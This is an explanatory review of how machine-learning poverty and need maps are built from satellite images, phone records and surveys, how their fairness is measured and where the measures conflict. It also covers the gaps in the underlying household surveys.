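# Fairness of AI-based poverty and need mapping across countries, compared with medical diagnosis and hiring tools

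## How poverty and need are estimated by machine, and who uses the results

AI-based poverty mapping uses machine learning to estimate how poor people are in places that surveys have not covered. The estimates are usually based on data collected for another purpose, such as satellite images or mobile phone company records. Related systems score individual households from a short questionnaire or forecast hunger by district. Governments and aid agencies use the results for statistics and, increasingly, for targeting, which means choosing which places, households or people receive aid.

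All such estimates contain errors. Aid budgets seldom reach everyone who qualifies, so an error can deny a poor family a transfer and give the money to a better-off one. Errors are unfair when they repeatedly disadvantage the same people, for instance when a model regularly overestimates the wealth of a city's slums. Such a model may still have high average accuracy.

### Consumption, assets and survey clusters

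A model has to learn from places where researchers already have household survey estimates of poverty or need. These estimates, called the ground truth, have errors of their own.

The most widely recognised definition of poverty is monetary: a household is poor if its income or consumption falls below a set line (Tan, Wang and colleagues, *Poverty Mapping*, a 2026 review). Consumption, the value of what a household uses per person per day, is the usual basis of poverty lines in countries where earnings fluctuate and many people work informally. The World Bank's international line started at $1 a day in 1990 and was $2.15 after the 2022 revision.

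Measuring consumption takes a long interview, so many surveys instead use an asset index, a score based on what a household owns and how it is housed. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) uses an index that runs from 0, for a household with none of the listed assets, to 100, for one with all of them, including a television, a car, a flush toilet and at least three rooms. Assets are only a moderately good guide to consumption, and a model trained on an asset index has the same limitation.

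Much of the ground truth comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme that has run more than 400 surveys in over 90 low- and middle-income countries since 1984. Its interviewers work in survey clusters, which are small groups of neighbouring households, each roughly a village or a city neighbourhood. Researchers average the scores within each cluster and use the result as one data point. Tan and colleagues estimate that running such a survey every year costs $1.5 to 2 million per country, and even a large survey misses most places. Nigeria's 2018 survey reached 14% of the country's wards, according to *Scaling Up Social Assistance Where Data Is Scarce* (2024), a World Bank paper by Okamura, Ohlenburg and Tesliuc. Researchers can use machine learning to estimate poverty in the wards that a survey misses.

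### One satellite map from start to finish

The steps are easiest to see in a fairly simple version that Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023) ran in ten countries, including Kenya, for *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*.

The researchers first match each survey cluster to satellite images. The survey programme publishes a location for each cluster but shifts it at random, by up to 2 kilometres in towns and 5 in the countryside. The researchers therefore use all the satellite tiles around the published point, between 16 and 88 of them. A fixed set of image filters turns each tile into 4,000 numbers describing its visual patterns, and the researchers average these across the tiles. Each cluster then has 4,000 numbers from the images and one number for wealth from the survey.

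The researchers then train a ridge regression, which is a weighted sum of the image numbers, on a random three quarters of the clusters. Training sets the weights to make the squared errors small, with a penalty on large weights to keep the formula from fitting noise. The researchers test the model on the remaining quarter and repeat the whole process 100 times with different random splits.

Once trained, the formula needs only an image, so it works for places no interviewer has visited. The research team behind Togo's emergency cash programme predicted wealth for squares 2.4 kilometres wide across the country, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. Metal roofs were one of the visible signs of wealth.

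The next step is to rank the places from poorest to richest and choose a cutoff. In the ten-country simulations, the cutoff is the poorest 20% of regions. In a real programme, the budget determines it. Togo first had money for the 100 poorest of 389 cantons, and later for the next 100.

Because this last step ranks villages by estimated wealth, its fairness depends on how the model's errors differ between villages. If the model overestimates every village's wealth by the same amount, the order stays the same and no village loses its place in the programme. But if it overestimates some kinds of village more than others, those villages move up the ranking and lose their places to others.

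Other teams use different inputs or ground truth. Pettersson and colleagues use a neural network that combines up to 25 images of the same place over time with night-time lights, trained on about 70,000 clusters in 38 African countries. Development Asia's *How AI and Satellites are Transforming Poverty Analysis* describes an Indonesian map trained on official poverty figures for villages and districts.

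### Phone records, household formulas and estimates of need

Models based on phone records use the same method with different data. An operator's records show how often subscribers call, whom they call, which towers they call from, and how much airtime they buy. Researchers survey a sample of subscribers, train a model to predict their wealth from these records, and then use it to estimate the wealth of everyone else on the network. In one of the earliest attempts, from 2015, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues used billions of records from Rwanda's largest operator, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with individual wealth. Phone records can be used to rank people within the places that a satellite map ranks, but only people who have a phone.

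A proxy means test is a formula that estimates a household's living standard from easily observed traits, such as housing, schooling and assets. Countries without reliable income records have relied on such tests for decades (Pritadrajati, 2026, *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*). For example, a Rwandan scorecard that Tan and colleagues describe has ten questions. Each answer earns a fixed number of points, and a table converts the total into the probability that the household is below the poverty line. Machine learning can set the weight given to each answer, but somebody still has to collect the answers from each household.

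Estimates of humanitarian need go out of date faster than wealth maps because hunger can change within weeks, while assets change over years. The best-known system is HungerMap Live, which the UN's World Food Programme launched in January 2020 to follow food security in more than 90 countries. The first version used AI to estimate food insecurity where a country had too little data. Version 2.0, released in April 2026, added forecasts based on rainfall deficits, flood risk, market prices, conflict and nutrition, as Steinberg reports in *In Somalia, AI is helping deliver food to hungry families* (2026). These forecasts are harder to check than a wealth map because aid that arrives in time changes the outcome.

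### How accuracy is measured

Two statistics recur throughout the literature. R² is the share of the variation between places that the model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average)

A model that predicts the average for every place has an R² of 0, and a perfect one has an R² of 1. R² can make a model look slightly more accurate than it is. At an R² of 0.75, the average squared error is a quarter of what it would be from guessing the average everywhere, so the typical error, its square root, is still half as large. Pettersson and colleagues' model has an R² of 0.75, and its 90% prediction intervals, the ranges meant to contain the true value nine times in ten, have a median width of 28.7 points on the 100-point scale.

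Rank correlation compares the order of places in the prediction with their order in the survey, ignoring the size of the errors. It is 1 if the two orders agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Across the ten countries Aiken and colleagues studied, R² was between 0.47 and 0.70 and rank correlation was between 0.71 and 0.83.

For someone running a programme, the more useful question is whether the right places end up on the list. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) judges maps by this standard, through the overlap between the areas that a map and a reference ranking each put at the bottom. The usual terms for the mistakes are exclusion error, the share of those who qualify as poor that the programme leaves out, and inclusion error, the share of those selected who do not qualify. (Computer scientists report the complements, recall and precision.)

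Suppose 200 of a country's 1,000 villages are poor and the budget covers 200. If 130 of the 200 villages the model selects are poor, the programme misses 70 of the 200 poor villages, an exclusion error of 35%. It also gives 70 of its 200 places to villages that are not poor, an inclusion error of 35%. The two errors are equal whenever the number of villages selected equals the number that are poor. If the budget is halved and 80 of the 100 selected villages are poor, inclusion error falls to 20% and exclusion error rises to 60%. Most of that 60% is due to the budget, which can cover only half of the poor villages.

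Error rates are also hard to interpret without knowing what share of people qualify. Okamura and colleagues report that when a phone-record model in rural Malawi had to find the poorest 30% of people, both error rates were 58%. When it had to find the poorest 80%, both were 17%. Random selection would give error rates of 70% and 20% respectively, so the model improved on chance by 12 percentage points in the first case and only 3 in the second.

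### Ten years of satellite maps

Researchers began with satellite images of lights at night. In 1997 Christopher Elvidge and colleagues found that the lit area of 21 countries was correlated with their population, income per head and electricity use. But night lights can't distinguish among the poorest places, where estimates would be most useful, because those places are all equally dark. Daytime images show roads, roofs and fields, but surveys had covered too few clusters of households to train a large neural network on these images.

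In 2016, Neal Jean and colleagues got around the shortage of survey data by first training a network to predict night lights from daytime images, a task with almost unlimited examples. They then used the visual features it had learned to predict survey wealth. In five African countries, these features explained up to 75% of the variation in local economic conditions. In 2020, Christopher Yeh and colleagues estimated wealth for 19,669 villages in 23 African countries, explaining up to 70% of the variation. In 2022, Guanghua Chi and colleagues published wealth estimates for all low- and middle-income countries.

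The "up to" figures are best cases. Pettersson and colleagues collected results from eight papers and found R² values from 0.56 to 0.76, with Jean's and Chi's work at 0.56 and Yeh's at 0.67. The highest value dates from 2023, and their own model of August 2026 scores just below it. The papers use different data and tests, so small gaps between their results mean little. The team also trained standard image networks on its own data, which allows a cleaner comparison. These reached 0.65 to 0.69, against 0.75 for the new model. Better architectures therefore help, but the best reported figure has hardly changed in three years. In a 2026 review of the whole field, Tan and colleagues treat the maps as a complement to surveys and list representativeness, use across regions, interpretability and uncertainty among the remaining problems.

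### Who uses the results

Aiken and colleagues report that satellite-based maps have guided social assistance in Togo, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Malawi. The details in Okamura and colleagues' paper show that the arrangements differ considerably and that some use little machine learning.

| Programme | Choice of places | Choice of people | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Togo, Novissi, from November 2020 | Satellite-based poverty map; 200 of 389 cantons | Machine-learned score from phone records | 138,531 people |
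| DR Congo, STEP-KIN, from March 2021 | Vulnerability map from satellite images, flood data and a commuter survey; 71 of 369 neighbourhoods in Kinshasa | Five exclusion rules on phone use, no score | About 277,000 people |
| Malawi, pilot by the charity GiveDirectly, 2022 | Poor rural area near Lilongwe | Everyone, a proxy means test or a phone-record score, depending on the district | 12,800 people, 3,052 of them through the phone score |
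| Nigeria, national cash transfers, November 2023 | Machine-learned poverty map made but never used | Adjusted proxy means test on a registry that people joined by phone | 635,649 households from that registry |
| Togo, Greater Lomé, financed from 2021 | Index from satellite images and crowd-sourced data; 45 neighbourhoods | Proxy means test, then a check by the community | About 33,000 households |

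Speed was the main attraction. Togo took eight to nine months from the political decision to the first payment and Kinshasa took about eleven, roughly half the time needed to build a conventional programme from scratch. Less is known about who received the money. As of 2024, no rigorous study had assessed either programme's targeting after the fact, and the accuracy figures cited for Togo came from simulations on earlier survey data.

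More recent uses lean towards crisis response. In 2026 World Food Programme staff used HungerMap Live to identify urgent need in Somalia's Burhakaba district, where the agency then gave food assistance to 48,000 people. The agency can reach only one in ten Somalis in need, so it matters whom it helps first, although Steinberg notes that the platform cannot replace assessment on the ground. UN agencies are also testing the use of phone data to detect mass displacement, as Geo News reported in *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026). In Bangladesh, GiveDirectly and the government have piloted the use of phone records to select recipients, which the charity thinks could expand rapidly. However, a 2025 working paper found that phone records there identified fewer of the poorest households than a proxy means test did.

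Medicine and hiring are natural comparisons because models in those fields also often rank people for something scarce, such as a place in a care programme or a job interview, and auditors have examined them for longer. Aiken and colleagues observed in 2023 that researchers had already documented bias in the allocation of health care, while poverty maps had received relatively little attention. In hiring, checks for bias predate the use of machine learning. Since 1978, US federal guidelines have had employers compare the rates at which different groups pass a selection procedure.

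## What counts as fair: the definitions and how they conflict

Researchers use several tests to check whether a map's errors fall evenly on different groups, and the same map can pass one and fail another. An example with an invented country makes the differences easier to see.

Suppose a country has 1,000 districts with equal populations. Of its 600 rural districts, 240 are poor, and of its 400 urban districts, 60 are poor. The government has money for 300 districts, the same as the number that are poor, and it funds the 300 that a satellite-based map ranks as poorest. These are 280 rural districts, 200 of them poor, and 20 urban districts, 15 of them poor.

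| | Rural | Urban | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor and selected (true positives, TP) | 200 | 15 | 215 |
| Not poor but selected (false positives, FP) | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Poor but not selected (false negatives, FN) | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Not poor and not selected (true negatives, TN) | 280 | 335 | 615 |
| All districts (N) | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Of the 300 selected districts, 215 are poor, so precision is 72%. Recall is also 72%, because the map finds 215 of the 300 poor districts. The two match because the number of districts selected equals the number that are poor. This means TP + FP = TP + FN, so FP = FN, and each better-off district selected takes the place of a poor one. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) sets up its simulations of Togo's cash programme this way, and therefore reports one figure for both.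 Within a single group, precision and recall usually differ, because the number of urban districts selected, for example, need not equal the number that are poor.

### Errors in the estimates

Some fairness measures apply to the wealth estimates themselves, before anyone sets a cutoff. Equal accuracy within groups requires R² or rank correlation to be the same in each group. Aiken and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for urban and rural areas in their ten-country study. Low accuracy can reflect the spread of wealth within a group as well as the quality of the model. If a country's cities are all about equally rich, small errors are enough to change their ranking. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* reports a rank correlation of 0.76 in rural areas and 0.52 in urban ones, and lists the narrow range of urban wealth in its data as a possible reason.

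Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for the group for which the model is least accurate, min(A₁, A₂, …). Machine-learning researchers use it so that good results for a large group cannot hide bad results for a small one. Which group counts as worst served depends on how accuracy is defined. In the example, the share of districts that the map classifies correctly, (TP + TN) ÷ N, is 80% in the countryside and 87.5% in the cities. This measure ranks the rural districts as worse served, although the map misses three quarters of the poor urban districts. Accuracy is higher in the cities because most urban districts are not poor. A map that never selected an urban district would still classify 85% of them correctly.

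Mean signed error is the average of predicted minus true wealth in a group, so a positive value means the model overestimates the group's wealth. The ten-country study also uses this measure. Poor groups tend to have positive errors because of shrinkage toward the mean, which makes poor places look richer and rich places look poorer than they are. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) reports this pattern in satellite-based wealth estimates.

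Because programmes select places by rank, both the ten-country study and the Togo study also calculate rank errors. For district i,

rank error = (predicted rank − true rank) ÷ N

where rank 1 is the poorest. The mean rank error is the average over a group. Rank errors sum to zero across a country, so one group's rise is another's fall: if the map places the 400 urban districts 30 places too high on average, it must place the 600 rural ones 20 places too low. Even so, the average can mislead. A district that moves from 600th to 900th place loses nothing, because it was never going to receive money. One that moves from 290th to 310th loses everything.

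### Errors in the list

The remaining measures start from the list of selected districts.

| Measure | Formula | Rural | Urban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 83% | 25% |
| Exclusion error | FN ÷ (TP + FN) | 17% | 75% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 71% | 75% |
| False positive rate | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 22% | 1.5% |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ N | 47% | 5% |
| Selection gap | (TP + FP) ÷ N − (TP + FN) ÷ N | +6.7 points | −10 points |

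Equal exclusion error means that a poor district has the same chance of being missed wherever it is. Computer scientists call this equal opportunity. In medical diagnosis, exclusion error is called the false negative rate, the share of sick patients whom a tool classifies as healthy. The gap in missed diagnoses is the difference between two groups' false negative rates. The corresponding gap in the example is 58 percentage points, with poor districts missed more often in the cities.

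Equal precision, or predictive parity, means that the same share of those listed are actually poor in both groups. The map nearly passes this test, with a small difference in favour of the cities, so an auditor who checked only precision would find nothing wrong.

The selection gap is the share of a group that the programme selects minus the share that is truly poor. Aiken and colleagues used it in Togo to compare groups by gender, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, number of children and marital status. They call it demographic parity, a name that other researchers use for equal selection rates regardless of need. One weakness is that false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) can cancel out, because the gap equals (FP − FN) ÷ N, where N is the group's size. If 60 urban districts were poor and a programme funded 60 other urban districts instead, the urban selection gap would be zero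 even though the programme missed every poor district there.

Recall, precision and the selection gap are closely related. In any group, precision times the number selected and recall times the number of poor both equal TP, so

recall ÷ precision = number selected ÷ number of poor

The ratio is 280 ÷ 240, or 1.17, for the rural districts and 20 ÷ 60, or 0.33, for the urban ones. So when precision is about equal, the group with too few places must have the lower recall.

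The four-fifths rule, used in hiring, compares groups' selection rates, so employers can check it without knowing who would have done the job well. Under the rule, set out in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as a sign of adverse impact. Applied to poverty mapping, the rule ignores need. In the example, the urban rate is 11% of the rural rate, so the map fails. A perfect map would also fail, because it would select 40% of rural districts and 15% of urban ones, a ratio of 37.5%. To pass with 300 places, the government would have to fund at least 105 urban districts, 45 more than are poor, and turn down at least 45 poor rural ones.

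Ratios are also sensitive to scarcity. If 40% of one group and 1% of another receive help, the first group is 40 times as likely to be helped. If a larger budget raises both rates by one percentage point, the ratio drops to about 20 while the difference stays at 39 points. Moon and Guha (2026) give this example in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* and apply the same reasoning to shelter data from a large North American city. They assume that the city houses families before single adults and can house only 5% of people in shelters. In that case, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else would get housing. The difference is about one point, but refugees' chances are 26% better, which narrowly violates the four-fifths rule. Moon and Guha think officials tend to see the small difference, while people in the queue tend to see the large ratio.

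### Why the measures cannot all agree

The best-known results on conflicting measures grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, an American score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings go together. In any group,

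FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR is the false positive rate, p the share of the group that is truly positive, PPV the precision and FNR the false negative rate. If precision is the same in two groups but p is not, the two error rates cannot both be the same. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

The formula assumes a yes-or-no outcome and a single cutoff. The conflict disappears if prediction is perfect. The formula matches the example's figures of 22% for rural districts (0.4 ÷ 0.6 × 0.286 ÷ 0.714 × 0.833) and 1.5% for urban ones (0.15 ÷ 0.85 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 × 0.25).

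Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the members of each group with a score of 70%, 70% are truly positive.
- Balance for the positive class: people who are truly positive have the same average score in each group.
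- Balance for the negative class: the same holds for people who are truly negative.

They proved that no scoring method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal shares of positives. Their proof assumes that each person is either positive or negative, and that the method has the exact rate at which people with given characteristics are positive. Real models have less information than that, which makes the conflict worse. The result holds whether an algorithm or an official assigns the scores.

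The example map illustrates the theorem if each district's score is the share of poor districts in its category: 72% for selected districts and 12% for the rest. These scores are close to calibrated in both groups. Among selected districts, 71% of rural ones and 75% of urban ones are poor, and among the rest, 12.5% and 11.8% are. Yet truly poor districts have an average score of 62% in the countryside and 27% in the cities. For districts that are not poor, the averages are 25% and 13%.

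How much this matters for aid depends on which measure is allowed to differ between groups. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) and *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) both show that precision and recall can be equal even when poverty rates differ, as long as false positive rates can differ. Suppose a better map selected 240 rural districts, 172 of them poor, and 60 urban ones, 43 of them poor. Precision and recall would be 72% in both groups, and both selection gaps would be zero. Only the false positive rates would differ, at 19% for rural districts and 5% for urban ones. The theorem is a smaller obstacle in aid than in criminal justice, because a false positive in aid gives money to a district that did not need it, while a false positive in criminal justice can send a defendant to jail.

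A larger obstacle is that such a map may not exist. To find 43 poor districts among 60 urban ones, a model has to distinguish poor neighbourhoods from rich ones within cities. If the next 40 urban districts on the original list included only 10 poor ones, and the 40 rural districts they replaced included 20, the swap would raise urban recall from 25% to 42%, but the programme would reach 205 poor districts instead of 215.

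Most agencies would also not demand exact equality. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) used the formulas and five real datasets to find that many models can keep false negative rates, false positive rates and precision each within a small margin across groups, even when prevalence differs moderately. Tight budgets often made this easier, as they do in the example. With money for 100 districts, 80% precision and equal recall in both groups, the false positive rates would be 4.4% and 1.2%, a gap of 3 points instead of 14. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that near-equality on all their conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, but their result still allows gaps that a programme could tolerate.

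*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that calibration, which COMPAS roughly satisfies, is a weak safeguard by itself. A map that gave every urban district a score of 15% would be perfectly calibrated for the cities, since 15% of urban districts are poor. But if enough rural districts scored higher, no urban district would receive aid.

### Why leaving out the sensitive trait does not help

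Withholding the sensitive trait from the model, a common first idea, does not prevent the fairness definitions from conflicting. They conflict in Kleinberg and colleagues' proof even though the method there does not use group membership. The targeting methods that Aiken and colleagues compared in Togo made no adjustment for group membership, and each left a selection gap for at least one group.

One reason is that other data reveal the trait. A satellite model can recognise a city without a label because dense streets and large roofs are visible in the image. If cities are richer on average, the model can learn to treat anything that looks urban as a sign of wealth.

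Leaving out the trait can also make the estimates worse. Suppose metal roofs are a sign of comfort in villages but cover nearly every house in the cities, including slums. A model that doesn't distinguish the two settings gives metal roofs one average weight, and so overestimates the wealth of slums. Including whether each district is urban lets the model weight roofs differently in cities. Auditors also need the trait to compare exclusion errors between groups.

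Counterfactual fairness takes a different approach. A model meets this standard if its estimate for a person or place would have been the same had that person or place belonged to another group: ŷ(group = a) = ŷ(group = b). Nobody can observe the same village twice, once in each group, so researchers have to approximate. Kondmann and Zhu (2021), in *Under the Radar*, did so for Indian villages with many members of scheduled castes or scheduled tribes, the official terms for two historically disadvantaged populations. They paired each village that had an above-median share of the group with the most similar village below the median, judged by location, poverty, electrification and population. They then compared the average prediction errors:

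bias = mean error in the group's villages − mean error in their matches

Unlike the mean signed error, this comparison distinguishes a model that overestimates the wealth of all poor villages equally from one that overestimates a marginalised group's villages more than equally poor ones. In the first case, the matched villages have the same error, so the difference is zero, although the model still harms the group, as Kondmann and Zhu acknowledge. The matching is the weak point, because villages with the same poverty rate may still differ in ways that affect the satellite data, such as their distance from a lit road. The definition also suits some groups better than others, since it is hard to say, for example, what an urban district would look like if it were rural and otherwise unchanged.

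### Which measure suits aid

Employers and universities may want, or be legally required, to select groups at similar rates, and Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to those settings. An anti-poverty programme, however, is supposed to select groups at different rates if their needs differ. Some researchers have nevertheless applied the same idea to mapping need. Yesmin and Akter (2025), in *Toward Equitable Recovery*, trained a model to predict flood damage in 87 subdistricts of Bangladesh and penalised it for retaining information about which district a place was in. The largest difference between districts' average predictions fell from $6.5 million to $3.8 million, which they count as a gain in fairness. But the 2022 floods hit some districts much harder than others. Sunamganj, which was 94% under water, suffered $160 million of the $406 million in total damage, so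 a perfect prediction would do badly on this measure. Badly flooded wetland areas did move up the ranking in their test of 17 subdistricts, but the measure doesn't guarantee that result.

One advantage of equal selection rates is that an auditor can check them without ground truth. Exclusion error depends on who a survey classifies as poor. In the data behind *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, all 1,925 local divisions that count as poor are rural, so nobody can calculate an exclusion error for the cities. The paper warns that this does not mean there is no urban poverty. A very low selection rate for a group is therefore a good reason to check the survey as well as the model, although it does not prove unfairness.

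Bell and colleagues suggest comparing false negative rates when a system gives people help, which in aid means comparing exclusion errors. This suits a programme meant to reach the poor, and the measure does not improve merely because a group has many well-off members. If the example country gained 100 rich urban districts, none of them selected, the urban selection gap would shrink from −10 to −8 points and accuracy would rise to 90%, but recall would stay at 25% and the false negative rate at 75%.

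Exclusion error is also a flawed measure of fairness, because it depends on how far below the poverty line people are. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* makes this point about error rates in general. If poor urban districts are just under the line and poor rural ones are far below it, a model that is equally precise in both areas will miss a larger share of the urban ones. An agency can also narrow the gap in exclusion error by making its decisions worse. If it chose the 280 rural districts by lottery, rural recall would fall from 83% to about 47%, much closer to the urban figure, but no additional urban districts would receive money. An audit should therefore report the total number of poor people reached alongside the gap between groups.

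Economists often object to counting errors in the first place, because the count treats missing a destitute family and missing one just below the line as the same mistake. In their Togo evaluation, Aiken and colleagues also added up welfare with a standard formula:

U = Σ (yᵢ + bᵢ)^(1−ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)

Here yᵢ is a person's consumption, bᵢ is the transfer, and ρ determines how much more a dollar is worth to someone poorer. They set ρ to 3, which makes an extra dollar worth eight times as much to a person with half the consumption. The formula gives the most weight to reaching the very poorest, whatever group they belong to, so the list it ranks highest can have unequal exclusion errors across groups. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) describes the same divide between disciplines, with computer scientists mostly imposing fairness as a constraint on decisions and economists stressing the effects on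 welfare.

*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, a 2024 paper on unemployment services, argues that it often makes no sense to call a prediction fair or unfair without considering the policy that uses it. The paper recommends that researchers instead estimate how the policy would change inequality. In aid, that would mean asking whether a transfer leaves poor urban families further behind poor rural ones, which also depends on the size of the payment and on local prices.

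Researchers can disagree about effects too. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) examined records from a regional homelessness system, using each household's estimated chance of leaving homelessness under each service. One measure was how much a household gained from the service it received, and another was how much less it gained than it would have from the best service available. Applied to the same past decisions, the two measures led to opposite conclusions about whether the system had favoured households with children or those without.

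## What the surveys measure and whom they miss

Most of these fairness measures compare a map with a survey, so they can't detect errors that appear in both. If the survey classifies the wrong households as poor, or interviewers never reach some of the poorest, a model that reproduces the survey perfectly will pass these tests and still direct aid to the wrong places.

### Assets and consumption rank households differently

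An asset index and a measure of consumption can rank the same households in opposite order. In an invented example, a farming family owns two hectares and grows most of its food, but has almost no cash and no electricity at home. Each person consumes $2.60 a day, including the value of home-grown food. A family in the capital rents a room with a television and a flush toilet but often runs short of food, and each person consumes $1.90 a day. At a poverty line of $2.15 a day, only the tenants are poor. An asset index ranks the farming family as poorer because the television and toilet raise the tenants' score, while farmland adds nothing in the index that Pettersson and colleagues use.

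This tilt towards city goods is common. *Dynamics of inequality in child under-nutrition in Ethiopia* also warns that the wealth index in the Demographic and Health Surveys may reflect urban conditions more than a household's overall position. The study used a different survey, which also covers rural assets such as farm implements.

Data from Malawi show how far the two rankings can diverge. *Issues in the construction of wealth indices* sorted households into fifths by an asset index and again by consumption per person. The last column below shows the values expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

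| Distance between a household's two positions | Households in Malawi | If unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Same fifth | 28.9% | 20% |
| One fifth apart | 34.8% | 32% |
| Two fifths apart | 21.5% | 24% |
| Three fifths apart | 11.6% | 16% |
| Four fifths apart | 2.9% | 8% |

The agreement is only slightly better than chance. The study tried five ways of weighting the assets, and the share of households in the same fifth stayed between 27% and 29%, so a better formula would probably not help much.

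Asset and consumption rankings disagree partly because consumption data have errors of their own and change with temporary shocks. In *Assessing asset indices*, Filmer and Scott found that the two rankings are most alike where these shocks and errors are small. They also found that conclusions about inequality in schooling, health care and child mortality are much the same whichever measure researchers use. An asset index can therefore describe a country's inequalities well and still be a poor guide to which household should get a payment.

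The other cause is food, because a whole household can share a roof or a television but each person needs their own meals. A family of eight and a family of three with the same possessions have the same asset score, although the larger family may have much less to eat per person. Filmer and Scott found that asset and consumption rankings agreed least where food and other individually consumed goods dominate spending, as they usually do in the poorest places. Adjusting consumption for what large households save by sharing brought the rankings somewhat closer.

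Averaging over an area cancels some of the noise in individual households' data, so the two measures should agree better on a map. But it can't remove a difference that the whole area shares, so a village of farmers like the family above would still look poorer by assets than by consumption.

Map makers still have practical reasons to prefer assets. Many surveys don't measure income or spending, and assets are easier to predict from images. *Predicting household socioeconomic position in Mozambique using satellite and household imagery* (2024) combined satellite images with photographs of 11 parts of each home, such as the kitchen and the light source, and predicted assets better than either spending or income. According to the study, rural assets reflect savings built up slowly over years. They are therefore a weak target for emergency aid, since a family that lost its income last month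 still has its metal roof. A team that picks the target with the highest R² will tend to pick assets, even if the programme isn't meant to relieve a shortage of them.

The choice of poverty measure also complicates comparisons between countries. The ten-country study by Aiken and colleagues used household income for the United States, estimated consumption for India and asset indices for the other eight, so a difference in accuracy between India and Kenya may partly reflect the different measures the model had to predict. Developers in other fields also have to choose what their models predict, for example when they use the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for health need or train a hiring model on past hiring decisions.

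### One number for each place

Even with the right measure, a map gives each area a single figure. *Comparison of spatial interpolation methods to create high-resolution poverty maps* points out that the standard way of mapping survey and census data treats welfare as uniform within each area.

Suppose that in the invented country from the previous section, 70% of people in the 300 poor districts are poor, and 20% of people in the other 700. The districts have equal populations, so 40% of the country's poor people live outside the poor districts. A program that used a perfect map to give money to everyone in the 300 poorest districts would miss all of them, and 30% of its recipients would not be poor. The district-level exclusion error would still be zero. Mapping smaller areas reduces the problem if the model can tell them apart, but Tan and colleagues stress that a map's real resolution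 depends on the scale at which its predictions remain accurate, however fine the images are.

Targeting households instead of areas still misses differences within households, because surveys usually divide a household's consumption equally among its members. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2019), in *Most of Africa's Nutritionally Deprived Women and Children*, tested how well household wealth and consumption identify undernourished people in sub-Saharan Africa. About three quarters of underweight women and undernourished children lived outside the poorest 20% of households, and about half lived outside the poorest 40%. If undernutrition were unrelated to household wealth, the figures would be roughly 80% and 60%. A programme that perfectly identified the poorest fifth of households would therefore reach about a quarter of these women and children, compared with a fifth if it chose the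 same number of households at random.

Undernutrition is not the same as poverty. Disease or dirty water can leave a child underweight in a home with enough food, and a cash transfer may not be the remedy. But an agency that uses a wealth map to direct nutrition aid relies on a link between poverty and undernutrition that is weak in these figures, and the people it misses are disproportionately hard to find by any household measure.

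### People outside the sample

A household survey selects places from a list, usually taken from the last census, and then selects dwellings from a list for each chosen place. This method misses people who sleep on the street. Nomadic families may be elsewhere when the interviewers arrive, and an informal settlement that has grown since the census may be missing or listed at a fraction of its size. Samples designed for ordinary households often exclude camps, and survey teams avoid districts where fighting makes travel dangerous.

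A satellite model still produces estimates for these places, even though it was trained on no examples from them. Because they contain no survey clusters, its errors there don't lower its published R². The finished map has no blank areas, so an agency can't tell from it where survey data were missing. The number of people affected is also uncertain, partly because population counts have similar gaps, including in rural areas.

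Tan and colleagues write that surveys are often sparse where deprivation is most severe. They cite a 2015 World Bank assessment that found censuses and surveys inadequate for monitoring poverty in more than a third of low- and middle-income countries. In *We Don't Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts*, the Center for Global Development, a think tank, called for representative data from humanitarian settings. Its article *Impact Data Helped Saved PEPFAR* (2026) adds that, because of cuts to data collection, aid agencies did not know where many food-insecure people were in 2025.

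### The Demographic and Health Surveys after the 2025 cuts

The Demographic and Health Surveys suffered the largest loss. They supplied the ground truth for seven of the ten countries in Aiken and colleagues' study and for all of Pettersson and colleagues' clusters. In early 2025 the US government, the main funder, cancelled a $236.8 million contract with ICF, the company that ran the programme, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. The contract was meant to last until 2029.

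Abdel Ghany (2026) told a committee of the British parliament in *Written evidence* that about 60 planned surveys were affected, including surveys already in progress for 25 countries. The programme's website was frozen until June 2025. Registered users could still get existing data, but nobody could request access for a new project. Some researchers shared datasets without permission because they feared the archive would vanish.

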